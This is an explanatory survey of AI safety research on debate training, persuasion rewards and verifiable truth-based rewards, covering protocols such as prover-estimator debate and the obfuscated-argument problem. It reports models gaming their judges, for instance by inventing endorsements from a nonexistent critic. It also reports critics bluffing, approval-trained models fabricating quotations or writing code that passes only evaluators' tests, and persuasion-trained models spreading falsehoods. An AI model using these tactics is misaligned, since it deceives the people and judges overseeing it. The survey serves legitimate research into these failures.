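# Combining adversarial debate and truth-seeking objectives in training AI systems

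## What debate training and truth-based rewards are

Debate training has two AI models argue over an answer in front of a judge and rewards each according to how well it convinces that judge. In truth-based training, a program or sometimes a trusted expert checks a model's answer against the correct one, and the reward doesn't depend on how convincing anyone finds the argument. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems whose work is too complicated for a person to judge directly. Rewards for verified answers have since become the usual way to train reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. Whether one training process can or should use both rewards is disputed, and much of the dispute is about exactly what each one rewards.

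### One question, two rewards

Both methods are forms of reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt receives a numerical score (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model gets better at whatever raises the reward, which may not be what the developer intended.

A maths question from a US school competition illustrates the difference between the rewards. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, includes the question in its published training transcripts. During the day, a boss adds nine letters, numbered 1 to 9, to the top of a secretary's pile, one at a time and in order. Whenever there is time, the secretary types the top letter. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. How many different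 typing orders are possible after lunch, counting the case where no letters remain?

The model answered 128. It counted 2⁷ = 128 possible piles, since each of letters 1 to 7 is either still on the pile or not, but it wrongly assumed that letter 9 always arrives next and is typed first. If letters 2 and 5 are still waiting, the secretary might type 9 before 5, between 5 and 2, or after both, depending on when it arrives, or might have typed it before lunch. That makes four orders where the model counted one. In general, *k* waiting letters allow *k* + 2 orders, and adding this up over all 128 piles gives 448 + 256 = 704, which is the answer in Po-Shen Loh's *1988 AIME Problem 15*.

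In a debate on this question, the proposer gives and defends an answer, here by writing out the solution ending in 128. The critic reads the solution and replies, usually by attacking it. One sentence would be enough to point out that, with 2 and 5 on the pile, the secretary could type 5 before letter 9 arrives, and that the count omits this order. The judge then reads the question, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is right. A judge can be a person or a model, and is usually weaker than the debaters. Kenton and colleagues used a smaller model that stayed fixed throughout training and voted eight times on each debate. The proposer's reward *r* is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*.

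This is a *persuasion reward*, meaning that it depends on whether the judge was convinced. It is also a *constant-sum* reward, because the two debaters' rewards always add up to the same total. The 2018 proposal used a zero-sum game, which differs only by a fixed shift in the scores. Because the sum is constant, neither debater has a reason to go easy on the other. But a critic facing a correct solution can then get a reward only by convincing the judge that the solution is wrong.

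The *truth-grounded reward* involves no judge. A program extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference answer, the *ground truth* for this question. An answer of 704 earns 1 and an answer of 128 earns 0, however the solution reads. Researchers call training with this kind of reward reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. For code, the check is typically a suite of tests, and for formal mathematics it can be a proof checker. The check can be narrow. In these maths tasks it covers only the final answer, so a proposer who reached 704 through two mistakes that cancelled out would still earn full marks.

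With some made-up votes, the payments for the secretary's question look like this:

| Final answer | Votes for the proposer | Persuasion reward, proposer | Persuasion reward, critic | Truth-grounded reward, proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (wrong) | 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 128 (wrong) | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 704 (right) | 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 704 (right) | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

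The top and bottom rows are a problem because the judge rewards the wrong thing. Something close to the top row happened in a training run with no critic, where the model's reward was simply the judge's verdict on its solution. Training on another model's verdict is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and a debate before an AI judge is RLAIF with an opponent added. Late in that run, the model had begun padding its solutions with invented endorsements. In the middle of the letters problem, it wrote that "Bob can't find flaws", although Bob was the name of a critic that did not exist in this run, and it also made up a favourable opinion from the judge. The real judge restated the argument, called it sound and accepted the model's answer of 128.

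*Judge hacking* means winning the judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of being right. Kenton and colleagues measure how well the judge's verdicts correlate with the correctness of the answers during training, and they count a falling correlation as hacking. A critic can also hack a judge by getting it to reject good work.

Their transcripts also include debates that went as the designers would hope. In one, the proposer minimised an expression by using a boundary value, the critic pointed out in under 100 words that no permitted numbers reach that value, and the judge ruled against the proposer. In another, the critic made up an objection to a correct solution about logarithms, and the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed it. These hand-picked cases illustrate how the game works, but they can't be used to estimate how often it succeeds.

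Experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues to the judge with no opponent. Julian Michael's *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a consultant with a 50/50 chance of having to argue for the wrong answer, as a stand-in for ordinary training on human feedback. The single model in the letters example instead defended whatever answer it had reached. A consultant with an assigned side has to mislead the judge half the time, so beating it is a different result from beating a consultant that chooses its own answer.

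### What people mean by "debate"

The word covers at least three practices, and results about one of them often say little about the others.

Debate *training* changes the debaters' weights. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models this way in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, as did the DeepMind team. The debate need not continue after training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they keep only the proposer's first response at deployment. They use the critic to make the training signal accurate, and accept that it may lie in the process, much as a defence attorney argues the client's case regardless of guilt.

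Debate can also help a judge without any training of the debaters. Two finished models argue, and the judge reads the exchange before deciding the question. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies this form of debate. Debate of this kind succeeds if the judge decides better, while debate training succeeds if the proposer learns to give better answers. A protocol could plausibly do well on one measure and badly on the other.

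Another method is discussion until agreement, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise until they converge, without a judge or a winner. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* reports a 2023 finding that this made models more accurate. Kenton and colleagues cite later work in which it did no better on reasoning problems than a majority vote over the same number of answers. The models in these discussions aren't rewarded for persuasion, so the results are poor evidence about what a persuasion reward does.

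### What people mean by "truth-seeking"

"Truth-seeking" is, if anything, the looser term. Its plainest sense is being correct, and this is what an answer checker pays for.

A model can be accurate without being calibrated, which means being right about 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the 1-or-0 reward does nothing to encourage calibration. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and an admission of ignorance gets the same 0 as a mistake, so the model may as well guess. They trained one model with the plain reward and another with an added penalty for misplaced confidence, based on a proper scoring rule (a formula under which stating one's true confidence gives the best expected score). On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the two models were about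 equally accurate, at 63.0% and 62.1%, but the average gap between stated confidence and actual success was 0.37 for the first and 0.03 for the second. A truth-based reward can therefore produce correct answers but very poor calibration, unless the designer also rewards calibration.

The remaining sense is honesty, meaning that a model does not assert what it believes to be false. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate this from accuracy by asking about the same fact in two ways. They use neutral questions to establish the model's belief, then a prompt that pressures the model to say something else, for instance in a press statement. They count a statement that contradicts the belief as a lie, and a belief that contradicts the facts as an inaccuracy. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87)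 and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). "Belief" here means only a consistent answer to neutral questions, which is a reasonable working definition but does not show what is happening inside the model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) goes further, stating that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what a system assesses to be true.

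Neither reward is given for honesty itself. One proposer might work out 704 privately but write 128 because it is easier to argue for, while another might sincerely arrive at 128. The answer checker gives both 0 because 128 is wrong, and a gullible judge gives both 1.

A critic who argues an assigned side is also not obviously dishonest. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists truthfulness and calibration as separate properties and applies its honesty norms only to sincere assertions. A persuasive essay written on request is a performative assertion, which both parties know is not the writer's own view, so it is not a lie. The DeepMind judge is warned that the critic has orders to find flaws even in correct solutions. That warning seems enough to keep one-sided argument from being dishonest. It is harder to see how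 it could do the same for a made-up quotation from the proposer's solution, which the judge would take as a report of what the solution contains.

### Why anyone would want both

Ground truth exists mostly for questions that are easy to check. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of these training methods, notes that RLVR applies only where someone can objectively verify the output, and that even there the reward usually captures a narrow notion of quality. Brown-Cohen and Kenton call such tasks crisp and the rest fuzzy, and argue that nearly every task has some fuzzy part. For example, a coding agent should write maintainable code, which tests do not measure. Automatic checks can also be gamed, since an agent might learn to pass the tests by tampering with them.

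A judge, by contrast, can give a verdict on anything, including an essay, a research plan or a record of an agent's work that runs to millions of words, which no person could read quickly enough to supply a training signal. But the verdict may be wrong in ways that a model can learn to exploit. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a model trained hard enough against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the process stops it, and they propose debate as a way to prevent this. Human judges may have exploitable flaws too. Bowman (2023) conceded in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that the approach fails if people have blind spots that no amount of correction removes.

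A *combined design* is a training process that uses both rewards, in the hope that each might make up for the other's weakness. Kenton and colleagues remark, however, that if a task had ground-truth labels, one would use those instead of a judge. The persuasion reward therefore looks redundant on questions whose answers can be checked, and the truth-grounded reward is unavailable on the rest. A combined design has to help in some less direct way, for example if good habits learned on checkable questions carry over to uncheckable ones.

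Partial checks offer some middle ground. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) deals with checks that can show an answer is wrong but not that it is right. In the letters problem, one such check is to try the proposer's method on a smaller case. With three letters, and letter 2 typed by lunch, the method gives two possible orders, but listing them by hand gives five, so the method must be faulty. If the numbers had agreed, the method could still have been wrong for nine letters, and a judge would still have had to assess it.

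Most of the evidence so far comes from questions with clearly right or wrong answers. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Quanta Magazine that the 2024 debate experiments used such questions, and that many real questions are less clear-cut. Researchers choose questions with known answers so that they can tell whether the judge has been fooled.

People who accept this still disagree about how to train models. Irving and colleagues hold that lying is harder than refuting a lie in a well-run debate. If so, rewarding the winner already rewards truth. Others would reward only truth, because rewarding a model for convincing a judge also rewards it for fooling the judge. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) keeps the exchange between models but drops the contest, so both models receive more reward when the final answer improves. Supporters of a combined design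 would keep the contest and use ground truth, where available, to keep the debaters or the judge accurate.

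## The view that winning a fair debate already rewards truth

Irving and colleagues based their 2018 debate proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that claim is true, a separate truth-grounded reward adds nothing. Supporters of this view don't think the claim is true of every debate, and much of the theoretical work since 2018 has gone into finding debate rules that would make it true.

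### How a lie gets caught

In the 2018 game, two agents each answer a question. They then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Neither agent is assigned a side, and both may give the same answer. In the DeepMind set-up, by contrast, the critic is instructed to attack whatever the proposer wrote.

One of their examples is a question about where to go on holiday. The first agent says Alaska and the second says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every beach and climate, because the debate follows a single line of objections until one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. An agent that switches its answer to Hawaii partway through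 loses. In theory, one line is enough because each agent picks the best objection it can find, and an answer that survives the best objection should survive the others too.

The same process should make lying difficult, because a liar has to support a false claim with further claims, at least one of which must also be false. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. Suppose, for example, that the proposer says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. It must also say how many lie between 1 and 50 and how many between 51 and 100. The true counts are 15 and 10, but its figures have to add up to 26, so it might claim 15 and 11. The critic challenges the second figure, and the proposer has to split that range in the same way. After seven splits, the proposer is left claiming that a single number is prime, perhaps 99, and the judge can see that 99 is 9 × 11. The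 judge only has to do some addition and check one number. Even for the primes up to a billion, about 30 splits would be enough.

This does not hurt an honest proposer, because every count it gives is true and the critic can only lead the judge to another true claim. The best opening move is therefore to give the right answer. Irving and colleagues hoped that when both agents play as well as possible, both will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

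Irving and colleagues admitted that training an AI system to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. They concluded that the agents must still compete, because the judge relies on each agent to expose the other's errors. The judge has no independent way to recognise honesty, so if the agents were instead rewarded whenever both were honest, they could agree on a consistent set of lies and both collect the reward.

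### The PSPACE theorem and the digit experiment

"AI Safety via Debate" supports the argument with a theorem from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory different problems require. The theorem replaces the human judge with a program that can do only fairly quick calculations. Working alone, the program can answer only easy questions. If one agent can show it evidence, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as a large sudoku. With two opposing agents and enough turns, it can settle any question in a much larger class called PSPACE, which contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

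One such problem is whether the first player can force a win at Go when the number of turns is limited. Solving it directly would mean searching an astronomical number of possible games. A novice who knows the rules can instead watch two perfect players play one game and count the score.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues called the theorem an analogy. It suggests that a weak judge need not limit how hard the questions can be, but it doesn't show whether people judge well enough or whether training would produce such debaters.

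The only formal experiment in "AI safety via debate" used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels of the pen strokes. It never saw a whole image, and without debate it got 59.4% right from six pixels and 48.2% from four. In the debate, two agents who saw the full image took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The honest agent won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

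In those debates the liar had to name its digit in advance. When it did not have to, and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, the honest agent's success fell to 74.4% and 59.7%. This fits the theory well, since a liar who has committed to one story is easier to refute.

The experiment is weak evidence about training, though. A search algorithm chose the agents' moves by trying thousands of continuations against the judge itself, so the results describe nearly perfect play rather than debating that the agents had learned. The agents could choose which pixels to reveal but could not fake one, whereas a language model can invent a quotation. The dishonest agent did best when the rules kept the honest agent from showing the decisive evidence. For example, it could often pass off a 5 as an 8, probably because the agents could reveal only pixels with ink, and the best proof that a digit is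 not an 8 is a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the prime-counting game, the critic has to identify which half of the range contains the false count. With unlimited computing power, it always can. *Debate update*, published by Barnes and Christiano in 2020, describes tests in which people debated physics questions under rules based on the 2018 proposal. Barnes and Christiano found ways to counter several dishonest tactics. For instance, a debater could no longer make a vague statement and decide later what it had meant, because the opponent could question a copy of that debater who did not know what had been said since. But they had no remedy for one tactic, which they called the obfuscated argument.

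An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong and neither debater can tell which. Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example using RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater can argue that it is prime by claiming that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to find the factors to say which. Splitting the range further doesn't help, because at every stage the honest debater can say only that there is a mistake somewhere.

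They don't think this trick would fool a judge for long, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss. To build one, a debater repeatedly picks a plausible subclaim that would be very useful if true, and that has perhaps a 50% chance of being true even if the final answer is wrong. With enough of these subclaims, the debater can support almost anything, and each step looks like something an honest person would say.

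Honest arguments can look much the same to the judge. In one honest argument about a physics question, the debaters had written out about 30 subclaims before they were halfway through, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step for the honest side to win. A dishonest critic can claim that such an argument must contain an error somewhere. The judge then sees a long argument that one debater vouches for and the other doubts, just as in the dishonest case.

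This is a serious problem for the persuasion reward. If the judge tends to accept long arguments, training will favour elaborate nonsense, and if the judge tends to reject them, training will penalise correct answers that are hard to explain. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find any flaw in it. The argument must therefore be short, or built so that its conclusion can be wrong only if many steps are wrong.

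### Rules that make obfuscation unprofitable

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, require the proposer to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The critic looks for a faulty step, and the judge examines only the disputed step. The paper proves that the honest side can win with a manageable amount of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and that the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. If a model drafts a long legal contract, for example, a person would need to read only a small, fixed number of its sentences.

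This view assumes that a debater can produce the full argument. A model may reach an answer in a few steps using concepts it has learned. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument a person could check might be too long for the model to write. For a large software change, the proposer would have to explain how and why every line works before the debate began.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to breaking claims into parts but give the critic an easier job. The proposer, now called the *prover*, splits its claim into subclaims, and the critic, now called the *estimator*, only has to state how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. At the end, a person judges one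 small claim. The prover earns a reward in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it named the direction of the error correctly. Before the last round there is no human verdict, so the rules compare the estimator's probability for a claim with those it gives for the subclaims.

Suppose the proposer splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can give each a 10% chance of being the false one and still maintain that the whole argument fails. Whichever subclaim the proposer picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only ten percentage points. If the proposer splits that subclaim in the same way, the next error is about one point. The proposer knows that the estimator's numbers are vague but can gain little by exploiting them.

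The reward for the estimator is close to a reward for calibration. Barnes and Christiano had found that rewarding only the winner goes wrong when debaters state probabilities. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, then 98% of the time a debater who says 99.99% will look better than one who says 98%. They therefore scored debaters with a proper scoring rule, the kind of formula that Damani and colleagues later used to train calibration. So even researchers who hope to do without a separate truth reward have had to build something like one into the scoring of the debate. But the score still depends on the judge's opinion of the last small claim, so it remains a persuasion reward.

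Prover-estimator debate also puts a burden on honest proposers. If a true conclusion depends on every one of many subclaims, the estimator can slightly lower each probability and make the conclusion look doubtful. The honest proposer therefore needs a *stable* argument, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, for some small ρ. A proposer that can offer only unstable arguments loses, even if it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prefer this to accepting false arguments. The first version of their paper contained an error in the definition of stability that undermined the main theorem, and a July 2026 revision corrected it.

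### Checking two thirds of the papers

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. The proposer splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic can then show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, which wins the debate immediately, or pick a subclaim at random for further debate.

In their example, the proposer makes a claim that the judge will accept if most published papers on the subject correctly support it. The proposer lists two thirds of the papers as supporting the claim. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers actually support it, so the proposer is wrong about at least one sixth of all the papers (2/3 − 1/2). These errors are all among the listed papers, so a critic who has no idea where they are can pick a listed paper at random and have at least a (1/6) ÷ (2/3)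 = 1/4 chance of finding one.

Now suppose that the proposer lists only 50 papers out of 99. One error would be enough to overturn the majority, and the critic might have to check all 50 papers to find it. Under the new rules, the critic can simply point this out, and the proposer loses. The same arithmetic gives the following figures for 99 papers:

| Papers listed as supporting the claim | Fewest errors if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds an error | Sensitivity |
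|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

The last column is one divided by the chance of finding an error. Li and colleagues use a general version of this number, called *fractional block sensitivity*, which they prove is equivalent to the stability condition in prover-estimator debate. The designer sets a limit on fractional block sensitivity, and any argument above the limit loses.

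Arguments are most sensitive when every step has to hold. A proof with 99 necessary steps has a sensitivity of 99, because one hidden error invalidates it. Most mathematical solutions, including the one to the letters problem, work this way. The theory therefore works worst in mathematics, where automatic checks are most widely available. It works better on questions that depend on many pieces of imperfect evidence, where such checks are scarce. To exploit this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could submit mathematical subclaims to a proof checker and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

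Sensitivity also multiplies as the debate goes deeper. If each split has a sensitivity of 4 and the debate runs through five splits, the critic is guaranteed only a 1 in 4⁵ (1 in 1,024) chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom. That is far better than checking everything, since splitting a claim into 99 parts five times produces about 9.5 billion small claims. But in the worst case a liar could win 1,023 debates out of 1,024, so the designer would have to run very many debates per question before honesty clearly earned more reward than lying. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

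The two protocols offer different kinds of guarantee. Prover-estimator debate has a *Stackelberg* guarantee, which applies when one player commits to a strategy and the other then responds. For each proposer strategy, some estimator does well against it, but different lying strategies may require different estimators. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so some wrong answers may get through. In the newer protocol, honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning the best choice whatever the opponent does. The critic can use the same method against every liar, and the guarantee covers each individual question. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but they have not trained any models to test this.

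### Competing persuaders in economics

Economists have for decades studied the similar question of whether a decision-maker learns the truth by listening to people who each want a different decision. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between such people brings out all the relevant information. They found that a sophisticated decision-maker who knows what the parties want may not need competition, because they can infer that anything a party withholds is probably unfavourable to it. For an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker, competition is generally not enough, although it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

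Gentzkow and Kamenica, in *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), restate one of the conditions from that earlier work. All the information is disclosed if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. A constant-sum debate seems to meet this condition, because whenever one debater gains from hiding a fact, the other gains from revealing it. In their model, the parties also choose how much information to gather, and completely opposed interests still lead to full disclosure, given a technical condition on the payoffs.

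These results support the case for debate, but they concern *verifiable* information, which a party can withhold but not fake. The pixels in the digit experiment fit this description much better than arguments in ordinary language do. The results also require the opponent to have the missing fact and be able to prove it, which an obfuscated argument prevents.

More recent work relaxes the assumption of two completely opposed parties. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) extends the debate model to many AI systems whose goals partly overlap. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study AI agents whose biases the designer does not know. They show that the designer can get close to the ideal outcome by making each agent's reward depend on what the other does, provided the possible biases follow a known and fairly simple pattern. Both papers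 suggest that competition can be useful even when the competitors are not completely opposed, although the designer still needs to know something about them.

### Why the critic may bluff

Kenton and colleagues defend a more modest version of the view. Since they deploy only the proposer's first answer, the critic may bluff as long as it keeps the proposer from gaining by giving wrong answers.

Suppose that, after hearing the critic, the judge accepts 80% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. Being right then raises the proposer's chance of acceptance by 50 percentage points. If a more aggressive critic lowers these rates to 60% and 10%, the judge rejects more correct solutions, but being right still raises the proposer's chance by the same 50 points. The critic's honesty affects the proposer's incentive only through these two rates. A harsh critic might even help, since the proposer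 has to write solutions that leave little room for objections.

However, this gives up one of the original reasons for optimism. Irving and colleagues stressed that their game contained "no adversary rewarded for fooling the human". The DeepMind design has such an adversary whenever the proposer is right, so the argument works only if the judge can usually detect the deception.

The DeepMind critic pointed out real mistakes in its replies, but it also used bold type and capital letters and told the judge that the solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. In preliminary runs without a limit on the length of these replies, the critic hacked the judge and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues therefore capped the length, and debate training then reduced judge hacking. They acknowledge that a cap may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle but genuine flaw.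 The critic's honesty seems to matter, since the designers had to restrict its dishonesty to make training work, although the restriction was fairly simple.

### What has to hold in practice

The theory needs questions that break down into suitable parts, and nobody knows how many important questions do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most claims are either precise enough for formal proof or robust enough for a stable argument. Barnes and Christiano were less hopeful, arguing that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something without being able to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. A doctor's or engineer's judgement may rest on having seen many similar cases, and it isn't obvious how a debater would split such a judgement into subclaims.

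Training also has to find the honest strategy. Irving and colleagues worried about cycles in which both agents become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer see any, and one then wins by lying again. Kenton and colleagues add that both models must be trying to win, since they could fool the judge together if they cooperated. For prover-estimator debate, the proof shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure for constructing one requires the correct answers, so nobody can run it. The bound on the estimator's size also grows quickly with the number of subclaims per split, by a factor of about a billion for ten subclaims. One attempt to train language models with this protocol has failed.

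Earlier proofs mostly treat the debaters as if they already knew how the judge would respond to any argument. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) instead model debaters who have to learn this from one verdict at a time. They construct cases in which opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. These cases show that proving honesty wins doesn't prove that training will produce it, but because they are specially built, they don't show that ordinary debate training fails.

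Finally, the judge must be reliable on the small claims at the end. Irving and colleagues noted that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and suggested using several judges or choosing people who judge well. The later proofs define the right answer in terms of human judgement, so they offer no protection if people are consistently wrong about some kind of small claim. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) argues that even a correct verdict does not determine which true facts the debaters choose or how they frame them.

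Occasional mistakes by the judge may also cause many more mistakes by the learner. Lechner and colleagues found problems in which the best learner makes, say, ten mistakes with a perfect judge, but roughly ten more for every debate the judge gets wrong. In the standard setting, where the learner is given the answers directly, each incorrect answer it is given eventually adds only about one mistake. These problems are a worst case, but they give a definite reason to prefer ground truth to a judge's verdict wherever ground truth is available.

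## The view that only truth should be rewarded

Some researchers would leave persuasion out of the reward. They argue that a judge who reads an answer can score only how good it looks, and that training strengthens whatever makes answers look good, whether or not it makes them correct. They can accept that a debate sometimes helps a person decide a question, but they object to making a model better at winning approval.

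Suppose, with made-up figures, that a judge accepts 80% of a model's correct solutions, 30% of its ordinary wrong ones and 90% of the wrong ones that cite an invented theorem. If the model hardly ever invents theorems, the judge's verdicts are a reasonable guide to correctness, and training at first makes correct solutions more common. But training rewards solutions that cite invented theorems more often than correct ones, so with enough training they become the most common kind. Testing the judge on the original model's answers would not have revealed the problem, because almost none of those answers cited an invented theorem.

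### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with human judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to give answers that people rate highly. Collecting a human rating for every attempt would be too slow, so developers usually train on an automatic score that imitates the raters. Wen and colleagues chose tasks with known correct answers but trained the models on imitations of human approval instead of on correctness.

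In the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model earned the reward if its program passed the two simplest tests available, since the human evaluators also tended to try only a few simple cases. People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program.

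| Task | What the training reward imitated | Change in overall approval | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | People's ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Users' general preferences between chatbots | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Simple checks by evaluators | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

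Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the difference comes from how convincing the wrong answers were.

The trained reading model invented statistics and quotations that people found believable, and it argued more consistently for its chosen answer. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test suite. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the suite, and its clear layout let the evaluator find the mistake.

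Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, using the same methods. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often than the models trained on approval. Their arguments on the reading task were generally unconvincing, and people often answered that they were unsure. The models were small and are now old, but the comparison is good evidence that rewarding approval caused the problem.

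Defenders of debate can reply that the model had no opponent. This reply seems strong for the programming task, where an opponent could have supplied one input on which the program fails, and the evaluator could have run it. An opponent could also have pointed out that an invented quotation does not appear in the passage, which an evaluator with three minutes might not notice alone. The reply is weaker for the arguments with subtle errors about cause and effect, because the evaluator would still have had to follow the objection and decide who was right.

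### Competing for an audience

Messages can compete without either side having a chance to rebut the other. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two competing messages. Twenty people simulated by another language model chose between them, and the writing model then trained on the message most of them preferred. Neither message could include a reply to the other, and the audience didn't see the original product description, biography or article.

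El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the sales pitches for misrepresentation and the other messages for disinformation.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the original model | False content before training | False content after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.1% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Sales | Llama | 56.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 52.4% | 5.7% | 7.0% |
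| Elections | Llama | 54.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 55.4% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% |

False content increased in five of the six cases, but not in proportion to the models' success. Qwen's sales pitches contained over 50% more falsehoods, but its sales barely rose, while Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. A second training method, which also taught the models to predict the audience's comments, gave similarly mixed results. The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* makes the trade-off look tidier by pairing a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The experiment shows that training on an audience's choices often increases falsehood, but it is much weaker evidence that the falsehoods caused the models' success.

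The lack of an opponent matters a great deal in this experiment. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. A rival seller with the same description could have pointed this out in one sentence. The economic results in favour of competing persuaders also assume that people can withhold facts but can't fake them, but these models could invent them freely.

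In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how far discussing political issues with language models moved the opinions of almost 77,000 adults in the UK. To make some of the models more persuasive, they trained a reward model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open models from the Llama family, this increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

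That loss of accuracy is small, but choosing among a dozen drafts is also mild compared with full reinforcement learning. Larger differences appeared elsewhere in the study. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o, for instance, was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In the most persuasive set-ups, the chatbot made 22.1 such claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. The averages across all set-ups were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation in the most persuasive set-ups, compared with 0.9 on average.

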